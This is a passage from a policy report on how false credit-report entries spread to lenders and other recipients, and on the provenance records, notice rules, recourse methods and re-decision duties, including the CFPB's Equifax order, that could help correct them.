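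- A letting agent's AI assistant saved a note that she has "very high debts", with no link to the report behind it.

The mortgage refusal also stands. Unless she applies again or the lender reopens the case, the corrected file has no effect on it.

### What each entry would have to carry

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, how it was changed and who received it. W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, defines it broadly enough to include everyone who produced, influenced or delivered the data (W3C, 2013). Six kinds of information would have helped in the case of the student loan.

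| Field | What it would contain | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The loan company, the original lender and both account numbers | The bureau could recognise the loan after another company took it over |
| Dates | Added in February, copied on 10 March, deleted on 1 June | The lender could see that its copy is older than the deletion |
| Matching basis | Same surname, eight of nine digits, different address | Staff could see that the match was weak and look for others like it |
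| Changes | Deleted because it belonged to someone else | A lender could tell a proven mistake from a debt deleted because the furnisher replied late |
| Dispute status | Disputed since 5 May | A lender reading the file in May would know to check the loan |
| Recipients | The reseller, mortgage lender, card issuer, score developer and letting agent | The bureau could tell all of them about the deletion |

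The matching basis is probably the most valuable field, because it can help the bureau correct many files after a single complaint. If the bureau knows that a rule matched records on surname and eight digits despite different addresses, it can check every file where the rule did so, instead of leaving each victim to discover the mistake alone.

Dispute status already has some effect. Fannie Mae says its Desktop Underwriter software notifies lenders when they must investigate a disputed account and confirm that it belongs to the borrower. If a bureau rejects a dispute, the person can also add a short statement to the file. Later reports must include the statement or a summary of it, but a lender that buys only the score won't see it.

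These fields help only if they stay with the data. If the reseller removes the dates and the account number, the lender cannot match a later deletion to its own copy.

### PROV, company standards and bank rules

W3C's PROV standard gives computers a common way to describe such histories. The tradeline would be an "entity", the match an "activity" and the bureau the "agent" responsible for it. PROV can express all six fields, but a bureau would still have to decide to record and send them.

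Large companies have developed a simpler standard. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 members of the Data & Trust Alliance, including American Express, Mastercard and Walmart, wrote the alliance's data provenance standards, published in July 2024. The standards body OASIS then took over the work. Its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) set a deadline of 12 June 2026 for comments on a new draft.

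IBM tested the Alliance's version on its own data. *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency* (Montgomery, 2024) reports that the average time to clear a dataset for use fell by 58% for outside data and 62% for IBM's own. But IBM made other changes to its technology and procedures during the same eight months, so the standards may explain only part of the drop. The test also measured how fast staff approved data, not how fast anyone corrected it.

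The Alliance's standards describe whole datasets, so the score developer could learn from a label that its snapshot came from a certain bureau in April, but not that a deletion in June affects one particular row. An AI assistant could still use one field, the data's original issuer, to see that two databases had copied the same late payment from Dun & Bradstreet.

The best evidence of how hard it is to get a correction to every copy and decision comes from banks. In January 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published principles for how banks should gather and report data on their risks. The largest banks had three years to comply. The committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* reports that ten years after publication, only two of 31 banks fully complied, and no single principle was fully in place at all of them.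 *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites a PwC analysis in which the banks' average score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, on a scale from 1 to 4.

Banks still find it hard to trace data from its origin to its final use. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) attributes this to old computer systems, data scattered across the bank and the work needed to keep the trace up to date. These banks are rich and closely supervised, so smaller lenders and landlords could hardly be expected to do better. But a bank has to trace the figures behind its total risk through every system it owns. Following a deleted tradeline is a narrower task, because the bureau already logs who asked for each file.

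### What Equifax has to build

The CFPB's January 2025 order requires Equifax to build several of these tools. Information about earlier disputes was scattered across Equifax's systems, and staff had to piece it together. Equifax must now keep a single record of each dispute for three years, including everything the person and the furnisher sent, every change to the file, and the outcome. It must keep recordings of phone calls for only one year.

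Equifax must also write new rules to stop deleted debts from returning. Under these rules, it must check for accounts that are probably the same as a deleted one, even if a different company reports them. A CFPB official can send the rules back for revision.

Rules that stop deleted debts from returning will be hard to write well. In the FTC's follow-up study, a deleted $487 collection came back as $817, so a rule that compared balances would have missed it. Comparing the original creditor and the date the debt first became overdue might have caught it. But two unpaid bills from the same hospital visit could match on both points, so a rule that checked only those could block a real debt.

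The order also requires Equifax to measure how often each furnisher's replies to disputes are illogical, how often people dispute the same item again within 90 days, and how often the furnisher confirms its own data. Equifax must use these measures to identify furnishers that investigate badly and those whose data it should remove altogether.

The share of disputed entries that a debt collector confirms as accurate should be read together with the share of people who dispute again. Suppose two collectors each confirm 90% of disputed entries. One may have excellent records, while the other may confirm entries without checking them. If 3% of people dispute again after the first collector's reply and 25% after the second's, the second deserves an inspection. A credit-repair firm may be raising the second collector's rate by sending it repeated claims, so someone has to read a sample of the disputes.

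Several other requirements address failures described earlier. Equifax's letters must show the entry before and after the dispute, and its website must give examples of the documents it accepts as proof. If a furnisher's reply makes no sense, Equifax must try to resolve the contradiction. It cannot reject a repeat dispute without reviewing the earlier ones. It must also review software changes that could materially affect credit files or reports, and monitor the results. These checks might have caught the 2022 scoring fault sooner.

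Outsiders will find it difficult to judge whether this works. Equifax had until January 2026 to finish testing its new website and letters on consumers, and about four more months to launch the website. It must report to the CFPB every year, but the order doesn't require it to publish the results.

The Equifax order should last until about 2031 if the CFPB keeps it in force. The agency reported in its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* (2025) that it had ended or modified more than 20 final orders and closed 76% of its supervisory actions. In November 2025 it ended a two-year-old order against another national bureau over security freezes, according to Sheppard Mullin's *CFPB Terminates 2023 Consent Order Against a National Consumer Reporting Agency*. In late June 2026, the CFPB's page on the Equifax order showed no such change.

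### The privacy cost of remembering

A bureau that erases every trace of a false debt protects the person's privacy but makes it easier for the debt to return. Keeping full dispute records puts privacy at risk, because they may contain copies of passports, police reports and bank statements that a thief could use to impersonate the people who filed the disputes. A list of recipients is also sensitive, since it shows where someone has applied for jobs, homes and insurance.

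To show the mortgage applicant why it put the loan in her file, the bureau might have to reveal another woman's Social Security number and address. It could avoid this by telling her only that eight digits of the number matched and the address didn't.

A late payment can stay on reports for seven years, but Equifax has to keep its dispute record for only three. A debt buyer could therefore resubmit a deleted debt in the fourth year, when the letters that disproved it may be gone. To block it, the bureau needs only the account number, the original creditor and the reason for the deletion. It could keep those details for as long as the debt could reappear, and discard the passports and bank statements much sooner.

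### Who tells the lender?

The rules on notifying past recipients differ in who has to start the process and how far back the notices must go. The table includes the FTC's 2022 order on Dun & Bradstreet for comparison.

| | US individuals (FCRA) | EU individuals (GDPR) | Firms in Dun & Bradstreet's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it? | The person, by naming the recipients | The organisation that made the correction | The firm, by naming the recipients |
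| Which recipients? | Those of the past six months, or two years for employment | Everyone who received the data | Those who received the record up to 60 days before the dispute, or later |
| Main exception | Anyone the person doesn't name | Where notice is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Anyone the firm doesn't name |

Under the FCRA, the mortgage applicant could have the bureau notify the lender that bought her report on 10 March. If the bureau had taken until October to accept her dispute, she could no longer have required this, because the right covers only lenders that received the report in the previous six months. Rebecca Sheppard's fight over her ex-husband's loan lasted longer than that.

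Article 19 of the GDPR, in *Rights of the data subject*, requires the organisation to tell recipients of the data about a correction, and to tell people who those recipients are if they ask. The exception for disproportionate effort could weaken this rule, particularly if an organisation has kept poor records of which customers received the data and then argues that finding them would be too hard.

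A Belgian case shows why a correction has to reach the source of the data as well as its recipients. A man asked Proximus, which publishes telephone directories, to leave out his details, and it did so. His phone company, Telenet, then sent Proximus a routine update that didn't mark them as confidential, and Proximus's software automatically put them back. The Belgian regulator fined Proximus €20,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Proximus had to inform both the company that supplied the data and the companies Proximus had supplied (*The controller of personal data is required to take reasonable steps*, 2022). The case was about consent, not accuracy, but the same fault restores deleted debts to credit files.

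Sending automatic notices need not be expensive. If half of Equifax's 765,000 monthly disputes led to a change, and five companies had bought each report, Equifax would send about 1.9 million notices a month, far fewer than the billion-plus tradeline updates it receives. The recipients would have more work to do, because they would have to find their copies and everything based on them.

Some people may not want every recipient to learn about a correction, because a notice about a deleted debt could draw an employer's attention to an entry it had overlooked. A bureau could notify every recipient by default but let the person remove names from the list.

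### When the cheapest change is a correction

Computer scientists use "recourse" in a narrower sense than this report does. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define it as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing facts about themselves that they can control. Their method looks for the cheapest such change:

minimise cost(a; x), so that f(x + a) = approve and a is in A(x)

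Here x is the list of facts the lender holds about the person, a is a change to those facts, f is the lender's model, and A(x) is the set of changes the person could make, such as paying off a card but not becoming younger. In the researchers' tests on linear models, which add up weighted facts, standard software took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest change or prove that none existed.

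One proposal is for refusal notices to list changes that would lead to approval. In an invented example, an applicant could be approved by reducing their credit cards from five to three, or by cutting their debts from $3,250 to $1,000. This is far more useful than a reason such as "debts too high", as long as the recorded facts are true.

Suppose a lender starts the mortgage applicant at 50 points, adds 5 for every $10,000 of savings, subtracts 0.2 for every $1,000 of existing debt, and approves anyone with a final score of at least 20. She has $10,000 in savings and actually owes $20,000.

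| | Points |
|---|---|
| With her true debts of $20,000 | 50 + 5 − 4 = 51 |
| With the false loan, which makes them $260,000 | 50 + 5 − 52 = 3 |

The false data puts her 17 points below the minimum. The software might recommend that she save another $34,000 or pay off $85,000 of debt. Either would take years, and neither is necessary, because deleting the loan would put her 31 points above the minimum.

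A false record of a foreclosure would be worse. Nobody can undo a past event, so the software would treat the foreclosure as a fact that can't change. It could then wrongly conclude that the applicant has no way to get approved, when a letter from a court might be enough. If an error instead favors the applicant, such as a debt missing from the file, they might follow the advice and still be refused when the lender discovers the debt.

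The same search could help find errors if lenders also applied it to the entries in the report. A notice might then read: "We would have approved you without the $240,000 student loan. If it isn't yours, dispute it here." The applicant would know which record to check before she changed anything about her finances.

### Rapid rescoring

Mortgage lenders can already get some corrections made in days through a rapid rescore. The lender pays a bureau to update an applicant's file quickly, then orders a new score. The lender must supply proof, such as evidence that the applicant has paid off a card. According to Experian's *What Is a Rapid Rescore?*, the process often takes two to three days once the lender has done so. An ordinary dispute can take 30 days.

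In May 2024, CFPB Director Rohit Chopra called rapid rescoring "pay-to-play" and accused the bureaus of profiting from their own inaccuracies (*Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the Mortgage Bankers Association*). He put the fee at $25 to $40 per file at each bureau, or $75 to $120 for one person at all three. The lender can't pass the fee on to the applicant, according to American Express' *What Is a Rapid Rescore?*, though it may recover the cost through its general prices.

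The fee is small compared with the extra $66 a month the mortgage applicant would pay at a higher rate. But she can't order a rescore herself. Her lender decides whether the loan is worth the trouble, and applicants for jobs or rented homes have no lender to ask.

Rapid rescoring shows that bureaus can act quickly when a paying customer supplies the evidence. That doesn't mean they could settle every dispute in three days, because confirming that someone has paid off a card is easier than deciding whether a daughter had permission to use her father's name.

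### Deciding again

A corrected score helps only if someone uses it. After an error, Fannie Mae had lenders either rerun the loan through Desktop Underwriter (DU), its automated underwriting system, or underwrite it manually. In 2024, it also required them to mark some of the manually underwritten loans with a special code showing how they had been approved.

After a "coding issue", apparently the Equifax fault of 2022, Fannie Mae's *Selling Notice* reminded lenders to send the company any corrected information. This protects Fannie Mae as the buyer of the loans, but it does less for people whom lenders had refused, because their applications produced no loan to sell.

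A better rule would require lenders to rerun a decision automatically when they receive a correction, and to contact the person if the result changes. This would usually be quick. In the FTC's 2012 study, only about a quarter of the people whose reports were changed moved to a better risk tier, so most corrections might need no work after the rerun, although the share would differ with other lenders' cut-offs. Each new score would still cost money, and mortgage lenders were already complaining about rising score prices in April 2026, according to National Mortgage Professional's *CHLA Urges FHFA To Accelerate VantageScore Adoption Amid Rising FICO Costs* (2026).

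Human review matters most when the file is still wrong. A reviewer who sees only the same report will probably reach the same answer, so the reviewer needs the applicant's own documents and permission to rely on them. Some evidence from the bureaus' complaint departments suggests that instructions matter. The same employees granted relief far more often after the bureaus relaxed their screening, though they may also have approved more bad claims.

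A new decision can't always undo the harm. The house the applicant wanted in March may have sold by June. A borrower who was overcharged is easier to help, because the lender can lower the rate and refund the difference. At $66 a month, the refund would be $1,188 after 18 months.

The Equifax order didn't require such refunds. The company paid its $15 million penalty to the CFPB. Divided among the 600,000 people whose scores were at least ten points too low, the penalty would have come to $25 each. But most of them probably lost nothing. If only 5,000 had received worse terms, dividing the money among them would have given each person $3,000. Paying the right people would mean tracing the wrong scores to the loans that depended on them, which requires a record of who received the scores. That record is often missing.

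### Cost, false disputes and weaker data

The banks' experience suggests that most companies can't realistically trace every record in full. It would be cheaper to start by giving each tradeline a permanent number and requiring buyers to store that number with the date of their copy. A deletion notice could then include the number, and a lender could use it to find the affected applications without reconstructing the data's whole history.

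A more serious objection is that credit-repair firms would have more to gain from disputing real debts if a deletion also triggered notices and new decisions. Whenever a furnisher missed the deadline to respond, the debt would be deleted and lenders would reopen cases using a less accurate file.

If bureaus recorded the reason for each deletion, lenders could be required to reconsider a decision when the bureau found that the debt belonged to someone else, but only receive a notice when the furnisher had failed to reply in time. Some honest people would then miss out on a new decision because their furnishers ignored them, so they would need a way to submit their own evidence. The FCRA currently lets people request notices about both kinds of deletion, without distinguishing between them. A single record of each dispute would also make mass claims easier to spot, since staff could compare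 the documents instead of looking only for repeated phrases.

Stricter rules could also leave lenders with less data. Because reporting to credit bureaus is voluntary, a small lender that finds the new duties too expensive might stop doing it. Its customers' on-time payments would then no longer count in their favor, as happened to Kwami Abdul-Bey when his mortgage disappeared from his file.

Removing an unreliable furnisher's data has the same drawback on a larger scale. For the store-card lender with 285 false defaults, removal would also delete 500 real defaults and 9,215 accurate records of people who had paid. The bureau would do better to make the lender correct its ledger first, and to hide only that lender's defaults until it does.
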